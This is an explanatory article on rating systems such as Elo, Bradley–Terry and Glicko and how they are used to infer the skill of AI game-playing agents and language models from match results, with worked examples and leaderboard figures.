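# Rating systems for inferring AI skill from game outcomes

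## Inferring skill from wins and losses

A rating system turns a record of game results into numbers meant to measure each player's skill. The best known is the Elo system, which chess federations have used since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted the same family of methods, first to compare chess and Go programs and now also to compare general-purpose language models that play games against one another.

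Skill has to be inferred from game results, but a player's win rate depends on the strength of the opponents as well as the player's own. Chess players were arguing about this long before anyone wrote a chess program. *Landau on Chess Tournaments* (2022) describes a debate in the chess journals over whether a player who does well against strong opponents and less well against weak ones is better than one who does badly against strong opponents but beats weak ones, since both can finish a tournament with the same total.

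The same problem arises with AI. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess-playing neural networks, gives each model two ratings. The first is based on the model's score against a single opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, set to a nominal strength of 2000 points. The second is based on all 64,746 games in the study, including games between models. In the second rating, the paper's own models are about 115 points higher and two of them move above Stockfish, while several models that had scored well against the limited engine drop. The models played the same way in both calculations, so these changes come only from the different set of opponents.

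### Games as tests of AI

Developers usually test AI models on fixed sets of questions, which become less useful over time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched the Kaggle Game Arena in 2025, gives two reasons. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, and once scores approach 100%, the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Asking people to judge the answers avoids both problems but makes the result subjective. A game's rules determine who won, and the game gets harder as the opponents improve. The Arena began with chess, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game of bluff and accusation that the models play entirely in conversation. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the platform had recorded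 147,015 games between 39 language models in ten different games.

For some agents, there is hardly an alternative to inferring skill from game outcomes. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that programs that train by playing against themselves can end up far beyond human level, and then only other programs can test them. Unlike a score on a fixed exam, however, a score against other programs depends on how strong they are, so a program that scored 80% against last year's opponents may be unremarkable against this year's.

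An agent here is any AI player with a fixed identity in the record. It might be a specialised engine such as Stockfish, which only plays chess, or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a neural network saved at some moment in its training. A single training run can therefore supply dozens of agents. A language model needs a harness to play, which is the software and prompts that present the game to it and relay its moves, so the agent is the model together with its harness. In some contests the model never makes a move itself. In *CodeClash* (2025), for example, language models write programs that compete against each other. The pool is the group of agents whose games go into one set of ratings.

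### The win matrix

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play each other different numbers of times. A plays B 100 times, winning 55, drawing 10 and losing 35. A wins 30 of its 35 games against C, and B wins 240 of its 300 games against C. If a draw counts as half a win, A has 90 points from 135 games, or 67%, and B has 280 points from 400 games, or 70%. B ranks above A by raw win rate, even though A beat B more often than it lost to B and did better against C, because B played three quarters of its games against C, the weakest of the three.

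The win matrix removes this distortion by recording results for each pair of agents separately. Each cell is the row agent's wins against the column agent plus half their draws, divided by the number of games the two played. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which pits 59 model-built entries against one another, reports its results in this form.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.86 |
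| B | 0.40 | – | 0.80 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.20 | – |

Entries that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 1. Averaging each row gives 0.73 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.17 for C. This puts A back on top, because every opponent now has equal weight regardless of how many games were played against it. But the average requires every pair to have played, and in a large pool some pairs never do. In the Game Arena, six models left the pool as newer ones arrived, and Plomecka and colleagues count 293 combinations of pair and game, out of 6,972, that the platform never scheduled. Filling such gaps requires assuming that results against some opponents help predict results against others.

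### Transitivity, additivity and stable skill

The weakest useful assumption of this kind is transitivity: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. "Usually" means in more than half of games, with draws counted as before. The matrix above satisfies transitivity. This assumption allows a guess about who would usually win a missing pairing, but not how often.

For that one needs additivity, which is a statement about log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A's 60% against B means odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. An even match has log-odds of zero, and seen from B's side the same pairing has log-odds of −0.41. Additivity holds if the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. In the example B's odds against C are 4, with log-odds of 1.39, and A's odds against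 C are 6, with log-odds of 1.79, which is the sum of the other two up to rounding. Had A and C never met, additivity would have predicted their result exactly. (The example is rigged to come out this way; real records only approximate it.)

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the additivity condition to the statistician I. J. Good. He proposed it in 1955 in the equivalent form that odds multiply along a chain, so if A's odds of beating B are 1.5 and B's odds of beating C are 4, A's odds of beating C are 1.5 × 4 = 6. They also show that if additivity holds for every three agents, one number per agent is enough to reproduce the entire win matrix. In this example, the numbers could be 0 for C, 1.39 for B and 1.79 for A, and the difference between any two of them is the log-odds for that pair. Most rating systems rely on this fact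 or a closely related one.

Additivity is a much stronger assumption than transitivity, and a pool can be transitive without being additive. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. These results are transitive, with the order A, B, C. But if they were additive, the log-odds of A beating C would be the sum of the log-odds of A beating B (0.20) and B beating C (2.94), which is 3.14. A would then beat C in about 96% of games instead of 55%.

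Pooling 300 games into one entry of the matrix also assumes stable skill, meaning that both agents were as strong in the last game as in the first. Their performance can still vary between games. Arpad Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, remarks that individual performances vary from time to time, so a ranking based on a single event is not always reliable. A rating is meant to estimate the level around which performances vary. The assumption fails when that level changes, as when a young player improves over a season or a network is still learning. It is easier to satisfy for AI than for human players because evaluators can rate frozen agents, whose weights (the numbers a network has learned in training) and harness do not change between games. Plomecka and colleagues use this to justify fitting all their games together, whereas websites for human players use methods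 that track skill over time. They record a model with a changed harness as a new submission.

### From Zermelo to TrueSkill

Ernst Zermelo's *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) gave the first known method for rating chess players with a probability model, which was additive. Mark Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains that Zermelo was concerned with tournaments in which the players had not all met equally often. The subject was then mostly neglected for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation made Elo, a physics professor, chairman of a committee to review its ratings. The federation has used his system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Glickman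 describes it as Zermelo's model adapted for simple calculation over large numbers of players whose abilities change. Glickman's Harvard report *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (1993) also dealt with changing ability, and later in the decade he published Glicko, which attaches a measure of uncertainty to each rating. In 2006 Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel at Microsoft introduced TrueSkill to rate players on the Xbox console, where people often play in teams.

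### Cycles

Rock-paper-scissors breaks transitivity because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Three programs that each always play a different one of these moves form a cycle, a set of agents in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No ranking of the three fits the results. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that Elo gives them identical ratings and so predicts an even match for every pair, even though the winner is always certain. Cycles can also occur when results are less certain. If each agent beats the next in 70% of games, additivity predicts that A should beat C about 84% of the time, but A wins only 30%.

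A circle of single results, however, proves very little. If the shares in the first, additive example are treated as winning probabilities and each pair plays once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.14, or about 7%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.86 × 0.20 × 0.40, also about 7%. So roughly one round in seven would look circular although the pool contains no cycle. Hamilton and colleagues give the equality of these two chances as another way of stating the additivity condition. A surplus of circles in one direction is therefore evidence against additivity, but detecting it takes repeated games.

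### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

When agents beat each other in a cycle, which one is best depends on the opponent. Several rating methods use game theory's terms for this situation.

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, and a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A best response to an opponent's strategy is any strategy that has the highest average payoff against it. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so the best response is to play paper every time.

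But the best response to constant paper is constant scissors, and the best response to constant scissors is constant rock, so the best responses form a cycle. Players stop having a reason to switch only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each move a third of the time, because every move then averages 0 against the opponent. Any other mixture uses some moves more often than others, and an opponent can exploit that imbalance to get a positive average.

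Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win less often than play that exploits an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves with equal probability only breaks even on average against a program that always plays rock, while a player who has noticed the pattern can play paper and win every game.

A win matrix has the same form as the payoff table of a symmetric zero-sum game. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) defines such a game by a matrix of win probabilities. Each player picks an agent to send into a match, as they would pick rock, paper or scissors.

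### Three uses of a rating

People ask at least three different things of a rating, and a number that serves one of them well can fail another.

One use of ratings is to predict the next game. Elo describes his system as converting rating differences into winning probabilities, and the natural test is to compare those probabilities with the results of games not used to fit the ratings. Rock, paper and scissors fail this test because their identical ratings predict even odds between any two of them, when one always beats the other.

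Ratings can also be used to rank agents. Only the order matters for this purpose, and ranking rock, paper and scissors equally is sensible. People can disagree about which order is right. In the pool where A beats both rivals 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, an Elo fit to equally many games per pair puts B first, because B has the higher average score. Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure, since A beats everyone. Someone who wants to know which agent collects the most points against this pool might accept B.

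The most ambitious use of a rating is to support a claim about ability, such as that an agent plays chess well or plans well. This requires much more than a good fit to the recorded games, because the claim also covers opponents and conditions outside the record. *CodeClash* describes using Elo to measure "absolute model strengths", but its formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change nothing. A model there can also win a round because its rival's program does not compile, so the rating partly measures the ability to write code that runs. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) is more careful. It rates saved versions of AI players against fixed ladders of human entries in 12 games and awards a gold medal for first place, but notes that a medal does not establish a head-to-head win over the human leader or optimal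 play. Ranking first in a group also differs from playing well in general. When the Game Arena opened, Google was about to name a chess leader among language models, and it stated in the same post that Stockfish would beat every one of them.

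## Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

When the results in a pool of agents are additive, one number per agent is enough to reproduce the win matrix. The Bradley–Terry model converts these numbers into win probabilities, and fitting it means finding the numbers that make the recorded results most probable. The Elo system uses the same formula but adjusts two players' ratings after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit normally uses all the games at once.

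### The formula and the Elo scale

The model gives each agent i a positive number γᵢ, called its strength, and sets

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An agent of strength 4 should therefore win four games in five against an agent of strength 1. Strengths of 40 and 10 would give the same prediction, because an agent's odds of winning equal the ratio of its strength to its opponent's.

The model can also use differences instead of ratios. If sᵢ is the natural logarithm of γᵢ, the same probability is

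P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The difference sᵢ − sⱼ is the log-odds, and the S-shaped function on the right, the logistic function, turns log-odds back into a probability.

The Elo scale expresses the same quantity in different units. A rating is Rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ, so an agent ten times as strong as another has a rating 400 points higher. One unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points. If i leads j by D points, then

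P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Lead in points | Predicted share of games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Only differences between ratings matter, so we have to choose a fixed zero point, called the anchor. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes each agent's strength equal to its odds of beating an average opponent.

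The psychologist Louis Thurstone published an older model in 1927 that uses the normal (bell) curve instead of the logistic one. Arpad Elo's original tables also used the normal curve. The two curves give similar win probabilities for ordinary mismatches but not for extreme ones. A player 800 points behind would win about one game in 100 on the logistic curve and one in 430 on Elo's normal curve.

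### From results to strengths

Suppose three new agents, A, B and C, play 30 games per pair, with no draws. A beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10 and A beats C 24–6. For any proposed strengths, the model gives a probability for each of the 90 results. If the games are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the entire record, called the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of strengths that maximizes this likelihood.

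The estimated strengths here are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 241, 120 and 0 on the Elo scale with C as the anchor. They predict scores of 20–10, 20–10 and 24–6, which exactly match the actual results. They make the record about 9,700 times as probable as equal strengths would.

In practice, people maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which has its peak in the same place and turns the long product into a sum. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes it in a form equivalent to

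ℓ = Σᵢ Wᵢ ln γᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Nᵢⱼ ln(γᵢ + γⱼ),

where Wᵢ is the number of games i won in total and Nᵢⱼ is the number of games i and j played against each other. The numbers Nᵢⱼ describe only the schedule. The results themselves enter through the totals Wᵢ and nowhere else, so it makes no difference to the fit which opponents an agent beat, once its schedule and its total are known. When everyone plays everyone equally often, the schedules are the same too, and the fit ranks the agents in order of total score.

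At the peak of the likelihood, each agent's predicted total equals its actual total:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

Balduzzi and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for win matrices, that the fitted and observed matrices have the same row sums. In the example, the fitted ratings imply that A should win 20 games against B and 24 against C, which matches A's actual total of 44. But suppose A had beaten B 24–6, B had beaten C 24–6 and A had beaten C only 20–10. The totals would still be 44, 30 and 16, so the fitted ratings would still be 241, 120 and 0, and the predicted scores would be wrong for all three pairings.

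When the schedule is uneven, Bradley–Terry strengths can rank agents differently from raw win rates. In the record from the previous section, B had a higher win rate than A because B mostly played C, the weakest agent. The Bradley–Terry strengths for that record are 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, which ranks A first. Given these strengths, the expected scores are 280 points for B on its easy schedule and 90 for A on its harder one, which match their actual scores.

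### The minorization–maximization algorithm

No general formula gives the strengths directly, because each agent's strength depends on everyone else's. Zermelo's solution in 1929 was to start from a guess and improve it repeatedly. Each round compares every agent's actual total with the total that the current strengths predict, and multiplies the strength by the ratio:

new γᵢ = γᵢ × actual total / predicted total = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)].

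If all three players start with a strength of 1, each is predicted to win 30 of their 60 games. A won 44, so its strength rises to 44/30, or 1.47. B won 30 and stays at 1, and C won 16 and falls to 0.53. Dividing all three strengths by C's gives 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. With these strengths, A's predicted total is 39.8 wins, still below 44, so its strength rises again in the second round.

| | Predicted totals for A, B, C | New strengths | Elo scale |
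|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Round 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 | 176, 109, 0 |
| Round 2 | 39.8, 31.7, 18.4 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 | 218, 124, 0 |
| Limit | 44, 30, 16 | 4 : 2 : 1 | 241, 120, 0 |

After that the error in A's rating roughly halves every round, and it is below one point after the seventh.

Hunter explains why this works by treating it as a minorization–maximization (MM) algorithm. The log-likelihood is awkward to maximize because the term −ln(γᵢ + γⱼ) ties two unknown strengths together. The MM method replaces the curve −ln x with its tangent line at the current guess. Because the curve bends upwards, the line never rises above it. The resulting function therefore minorizes the log-likelihood, meaning that it equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and is never higher elsewhere.

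The replacement function is easy to maximise because each strength appears in its own term, Wᵢ ln γᵢ − cᵢγᵢ, where cᵢ is the sum of Nᵢⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ) at the current strengths. This term peaks at γᵢ = Wᵢ/cᵢ, which is Zermelo's update. The log-likelihood equals the replacement function at the current strengths and is never below it, so moving to the peak raises the log-likelihood by at least as much as it raises the replacement function. Repeating the two steps leads to the maximum-likelihood strengths from any starting point, if a maximum exists.

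The method can be slow in large pools. Newman regroups the same equation into a different update,

new γᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ γⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)],

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. It arrives at the same strengths. Applied to the three-agent example one agent at a time, it gives A 221 points after one round and 243 after two. Newman also generated records of 50,000 games between 1,000 artificial players and counted the rounds each method needed to bring every player's chance of beating an average opponent within one millionth of its final value. Zermelo's method took 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. The gap was smaller on real data. For 623,727 online chess games, with draws included in the model, it was 1,750 rounds against 162. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also finds that Newman's version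 may be the more efficient alternative. For a few dozen language models the choice hardly matters, since either method finishes quickly.

### Undefeated agents and groups that never meet

Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. Suppose a fourth agent, D, plays ten games against C and wins them all. If D is 400 points stronger than C, ten straight wins have a probability of 39%. At 800 points the probability is 91%, and at 1,200 points it is 99%. A larger lead always makes the record more probable, so D's fitted rating grows without limit. Similarly, the fitted rating of an agent that loses every game falls without limit.

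The same problem can arise with whole groups of agents. Hunter cites L. R. Ford's 1957 condition that, however one divides the pool into two groups, some agent in each group must have beaten some agent in the other. If the two groups have never played each other, the results give no way to compare their ratings. If they have played but one group won every game, doubling the strength of everyone in the winning group always raises the likelihood. If a draw counts as half a win for each side, one draw between the groups satisfies the condition for that division.

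Real records often don't meet this condition. Newman had to leave out three of the 66 vervet monkeys in a study of dominance contests to get a fit.

The usual fix is to add a little information beyond the game results. Newman gives each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. This is equivalent to assuming, before any games, that every probability of beating the average opponent is equally likely. If D's ten wins had come against an average opponent, its record would become 11–1 and its rating would be 417 points above average. After 100 straight wins, it would be 802 points above. An undefeated agent's rating therefore depends heavily on how many games it has played.

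Agents with ordinary records move only slightly. In the three-agent example the imaginary games reduce A's lead over C from 241 points to 234.

Imaginary games also put separate groups on a common scale, but this assumes that both groups have the same average skill. If one group contains chess engines and the other beginners, their ratings will overlap until the two groups play each other.

The Game Arena uses two safeguards. The fit that Plomecka and colleagues describe for scheduling games penalises large ratings, as if ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 174 points. It has a solution even if some groups never play each other or one side wins every game. The public leaderboard instead adds a hundred-millionth of a win to each side of every pair, which prevents division by zero but is far too small to limit the rating of an undefeated agent.

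Pulling ratings towards each other can also improve predictions even when an ordinary fit exists. In 2010 the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict chess results better than Elo ratings could. *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) describes a winning system that, like Elo, used one rating per player and a logistic curve. Its main addition was a restraint on the ratings based on how many games a player had, how recent they were and how strong the opponents were. Sismanis reports that many other approaches in the contest overfitted the limited data.

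### Draws

The simplest way to handle a draw is to count it as half a win and half a loss, as the Elo system and the Game Arena both do. The fitted "probability of winning" is then an expected score, which equals the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. A predicted score of 0.5 could therefore mean that two agents always draw, or that they never draw and each wins half the time.

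Roger Davidson's model of 1970 adds a parameter for draws. In Hunter's presentation, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are in the ratio

γᵢ : γⱼ : κ√(γᵢγⱼ),

writing κ for the draw parameter. Draws are then most likely between equals, where their probability is κ/(2 + κ), and become rare as the gap grows. With κ = 1 and strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger agent wins 57% of games, draws 29% and loses 14%, for an expected score of 71%. Without draws the same strengths would mean 80%. Ratings from the two models are therefore not interchangeable, even if both use a formula with 400 in it.

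In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) found that the half-win rule is justified by Davidson's model of draws with κ = 2, apart from a change of scale. With this value, equal players draw half their games, but only about a quarter of games ended in draws in the ten English Premier League football seasons they studied.

Predictions that took the 50% figure literally were poor, but the ratings were still usable. Szczecinski and Djebbi scored forecasts by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so lower scores are better. In every season, keeping the standard Elo ratings and using κ = 1 only for the forecast gave scores within 0.03 of the versions with a better draw parameter. Typical scores were between 0.9 and 1. Counting a draw as half a win is therefore a reasonable way to rank agents, but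 forecasting draws requires a draw parameter.

### First-move advantage

Moving first helps in many games. In the Game Arena's records for Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Between equal agents, that win rate would correspond to a lead of about 82 Elo points. If some agents move first more often than others, a fit that ignores the order of play will overestimate their skill.

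One remedy is to include the advantage in the model. Hunter gives a version in which a factor θ multiplies the strength of whoever has the advantage, so that when i moves first

P(i beats j) = θγᵢ / (θγᵢ + γⱼ).

On the Elo scale, this adds the same number of points to every first player, and the fit estimates that number along with the ratings.

Another remedy is to balance the schedule. The Game Arena has each pair of models swap seats and replay the same random starting conditions, so neither gets the better seat more often. This removes the bias but can shrink the gaps between ratings, and a larger first-move advantage shrinks them more. Suppose A is four times as strong as B, and moving first multiplies strength by 16. A wins 98% of games when it moves first and 20% when it moves second, or 59% overall. A fit that doesn't account for who moved first gives A a lead of 65 points, when the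 real difference in strength is worth 241.

### The Elo update

The Elo update comes from applying the same likelihood to one game at a time. Let S be agent i's score in the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let E be the probability of a win that the current ratings give. The log-likelihood of this single game is

S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E).

The next question is how this changes as i's rating rises. In units of natural log-odds, ln E rises at the rate 1 − E and ln(1 − E) falls at the rate E. The total slope is S(1 − E) − (1 − S)E, which simplifies to S − E. A gradient step moves a number a short way in the direction that improves the fit, by an amount proportional to the slope. For i's rating that gives

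new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K(S − E).

The constant K sets the step size and includes the factor that converts to Elo points. The slope for the opponent's rating has the same size and the opposite sign, so with the same K the opponent loses as many points as i gains.

If K = 20 and an agent rated 1500 plays one rated 1700, the lower-rated agent's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If it wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and moves to 1515.2, while its opponent drops to 1684.8. If it loses, it loses only 4.8 points, which its opponent gains. If it draws, S = 0.5 and it gains 5.2 points. If the ratings are right, the lower-rated agent's occasional large gains and frequent small losses cancel out on average.

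Szczecinski and Djebbi note that Elo found this rule by intuition, without deriving it from a formal criterion, and that the connection with maximum likelihood came later. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) sets out the same connection for K = 32 using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The rule was practical in 1960 because it needed only two ratings, one result and a table of expected scores.

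### Speed against noise

A large K corrects a wrong rating quickly, but it also moves a correct rating further each time luck decides a game. The following figures are approximations for an agent that plays a long series of games, without draws, against equally strong opponents whose ratings are correct and fixed.

| K | Games needed to halve an initial error | Standard deviation of the rating in the long run |
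|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 30 points |
| 20 | 24 | 42 points |
| 40 | 12 | 60 points |

Doubling K halves the time a rating takes to approach its correct value but increases its scatter around that value by about 40%. With a constant K, the rating keeps fluctuating however many games the agent plays, even if the agent's skill does not change.

Chess federations therefore tend to start newcomers on a large K and reduce it later. The World Chess Federation uses 40 for new players, 20 for most others and 10 for players who have reached 2400. The Elo system does not track how uncertain each rating is, so federations have to use the number of games played instead.

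Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, tried to choose K from data. Using 4.6 million two-player games of Ludo, a board game with dice, they tested several schedules, including one with K = 60 for a player's first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that. They judged each schedule by how well its ratings predicted winners, using the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. At least in this game, the choice of schedule hardly mattered, since all of them, including a constant K of 30, scored between 0.548 and 0.554.

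The same study rated seven computer-controlled players from 184,000 simulated games and reached an F1 score of 0.87. Maitra and colleagues attribute the difference to the bots' consistent decisions. Consistency probably helped, but seven bots with different strategies may also have been much further apart in skill than most pairs of human players, which would make their games easier to predict with any rating method.

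### Why the order of games matters

An Elo rating depends on the order of the results as well as the results themselves. Suppose two agents both start at 1500, with K = 20, and play each other 20 times. If the first agent wins the first ten games and loses the last ten, it finishes at about 1466 and its opponent at 1534. If it loses the first ten and wins the last ten, the final ratings are swapped. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 20 games rates the agents as equal in both cases, because each won ten.

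This dependence on order can be useful for rating people. A player who has lost ten games in a row may have become weaker, and the later games are better evidence of current strength. Szczecinski and Djebbi present the one-game update as a simple way to track abilities that change with training, age or fatigue. A batch fit gives old and new games equal weight and returns something like an average over the whole period.

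The order of games carries no information about the skill of frozen agents, so the 68-point gap comes only from the order in which the games happened to finish. There is also no reason to make one rough update per game when a computer can get more precise ratings by going through the whole record repeatedly until they stop changing. This approach also works for networks still in training if each saved checkpoint counts as a separate agent.

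*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses the name BatchElo for fitting Elo ratings to all games together. This is the same as the Bradley–Terry fit, apart from the units. In AI research, "Elo" therefore often refers only to the scale, and a table of Elo ratings may have been computed without game-by-game updates.

### Batch ratings in the Game Arena

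For the Game Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, for example, Plomecka and colleagues refit a Bradley–Terry model to the accumulated games with the MM algorithm, then convert each strength γ to an Elo-scale rating of 400 log₁₀ γ. When new models join, the researchers shift all the ratings by the same amount so that the average rating of 15 unchanged models stays the same.

They also adapt the method to combine ten different games. The platform recorded far more results for some games than for others, such as 29,932 poker matches but only 8,838 chess games. To stop poker from dominating, they weight each result by one divided by the number of results in its game, so every game has the same total weight. One chess game therefore counts about 3.4 times as much as one poker match. The algorithm is otherwise the same, but uses weighted totals instead of counts of wins and games.

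Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined table with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of 59% against it, averaged over the ten games. GPT-6 Luna is last with 78 points, and Carbon's expected score against it is 88%.

Ratings for single games can be much further apart than the combined ratings. In chess, Carbon is 1,648 points ahead of the lowest-rated model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the combined ratings span 346 points. Models that are weak in one game are often better in others, which brings the combined ratings closer together. Sonnet 4.5 is 450 points behind GPT-6 Luna in chess but 17 points ahead of it overall.

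A lead of 1,648 points means odds of about 13,000 to one. The schedule allows at most 40 chess games per pair, too few to establish such odds. The figure comes mostly from adding up smaller leads between the models in the middle of the table, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that those leads can be added.

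## Uncertain and changing skill in Glicko and TrueSkill

An Elo rating of 1500 can belong to an agent that has won about half of a thousand games against opponents of about that level, or to one that has just joined the pool and not played yet. Glicko and TrueSkill distinguish these cases by storing both an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Both systems also increase the uncertainty over time, because people improve and decline. AI evaluators need the measure of uncertainty just as much, but whether it should grow over time depends on the agent.

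### Rating deviation

The Elo system treats precise and imprecise ratings alike, which Glickman (2000) calls its fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His standard illustration, quoted on the forum of the chess site Lichess, has two players rated 1700. Under the US Chess Federation's version of Elo, the winner of a game between them gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. But suppose the winner has just returned after years away from chess, while the loser plays every weekend. The winner's old rating is a poor guide to present strength, so beating a player whose 1700 rating is reliable should raise it by much more than 16 points. The loser's rating is based on many recent games, so one loss to someone of unknown strength should change it little.

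Glicko represents each player's possible strengths as a normal distribution, with the player's rating as its mean and the rating deviation, or RD, as its standard deviation. About 95% of the distribution lies within two RDs of the rating, so an agent rated 1500 with an RD of 50 is probably between 1400 and 1600. A new agent with the same rating and the customary starting RD of 350 could be anywhere from 800 to 2200.

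Glicko updates ratings with a few formulas that need only the two numbers for each player and opponent. Keeping a full probability distribution over all players' strengths at once would be more exact, but *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) deals with chess populations of tens of thousands, for which those calculations were too slow to repeat regularly.

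### A Glicko update

Glicko collects the games from a rating period, such as a month, and treats them as simultaneous. *Glicko-Boost* restates the formulas and describes an extended version that Glickman entered in a chess prediction contest.

The calculation starts with a discount for uncertainty about each opponent j,

g(RDⱼ) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RDⱼ²/π²),

where q is (ln 10)/400, or 0.00576, and converts Elo-scale points into natural log-odds. The discount is 0.99 for an opponent with an RD of 50, 0.84 for an RD of 200 and 0.67 for an RD of 350. It multiplies the rating difference in the usual Elo formula for the expected score:

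Eⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RDⱼ)(r − rⱼ)/400)).

An opponent rated 1700 with a large RD might really be a 1400 or a 2000 player. The average chance of winning over those possibilities is closer to 50% than the chance against a player who is certainly 1700. Glicko approximates this average by multiplying the rating difference by g.

The new deviation comes from

1/RD′² = 1/RD² + q² Σⱼ g(RDⱼ)² Eⱼ(1 − Eⱼ).

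Each game increases the precision of a rating, measured by 1/RD². Even matches add the most, because E(1 − E) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when E is one half. A game between players 800 points apart adds about a twenty-fifth as much, since the result was nearly certain beforehand.

Finally, the rating moves in proportion to the difference between actual and expected scores:

r′ = r + q RD′² Σⱼ g(RDⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ).

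This is the Elo update with the fixed constant K replaced by q RD′² g, which differs between players and shrinks as a player's rating becomes more certain.

In the previous section's Elo example, an agent rated 1500 beat one rated 1700. With K = 20, the winner gained 15.2 points and the loser lost the same amount. Now suppose the winner is new to the pool and the loser is well established.

| | New agent | Established agent |
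|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 1500 | 1700 |
| RD before | 350 | 50 |
| Discount for the opponent's RD | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Expected score in the update | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Value that takes the place of K | 403 | 9.6 |
| Rating after | 1805 | 1693 |
| RD after | 266 | 49.8 |

The new agent gains 305 points and the established one loses about 7. If the new agent had lost, it would have dropped 98 points to 1402, with the same RD of 266.

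The two expected scores do not add up to 1 because each agent's update accounts only for uncertainty about the other agent. To forecast a game, Glickman combines both deviations, using g(√(RDᵢ² + RDⱼ²)) in the formula. This puts the new agent's chances before this game at 32%, compared with 24% from the ratings alone.

### Inactivity and surprising results

Between rating periods, Glicko increases each player's rating deviation (RD) to √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350. The constant c describes how much skill tends to change in one period. One way to choose c is to decide how long an absence would make an old rating worthless. For an RD of 50 to grow back to 350 after 100 idle periods, c must be 34.6. The RD then reaches 61 after one idle period and 120 after ten. The rating itself does not change, since a break could have made the player better or worse.

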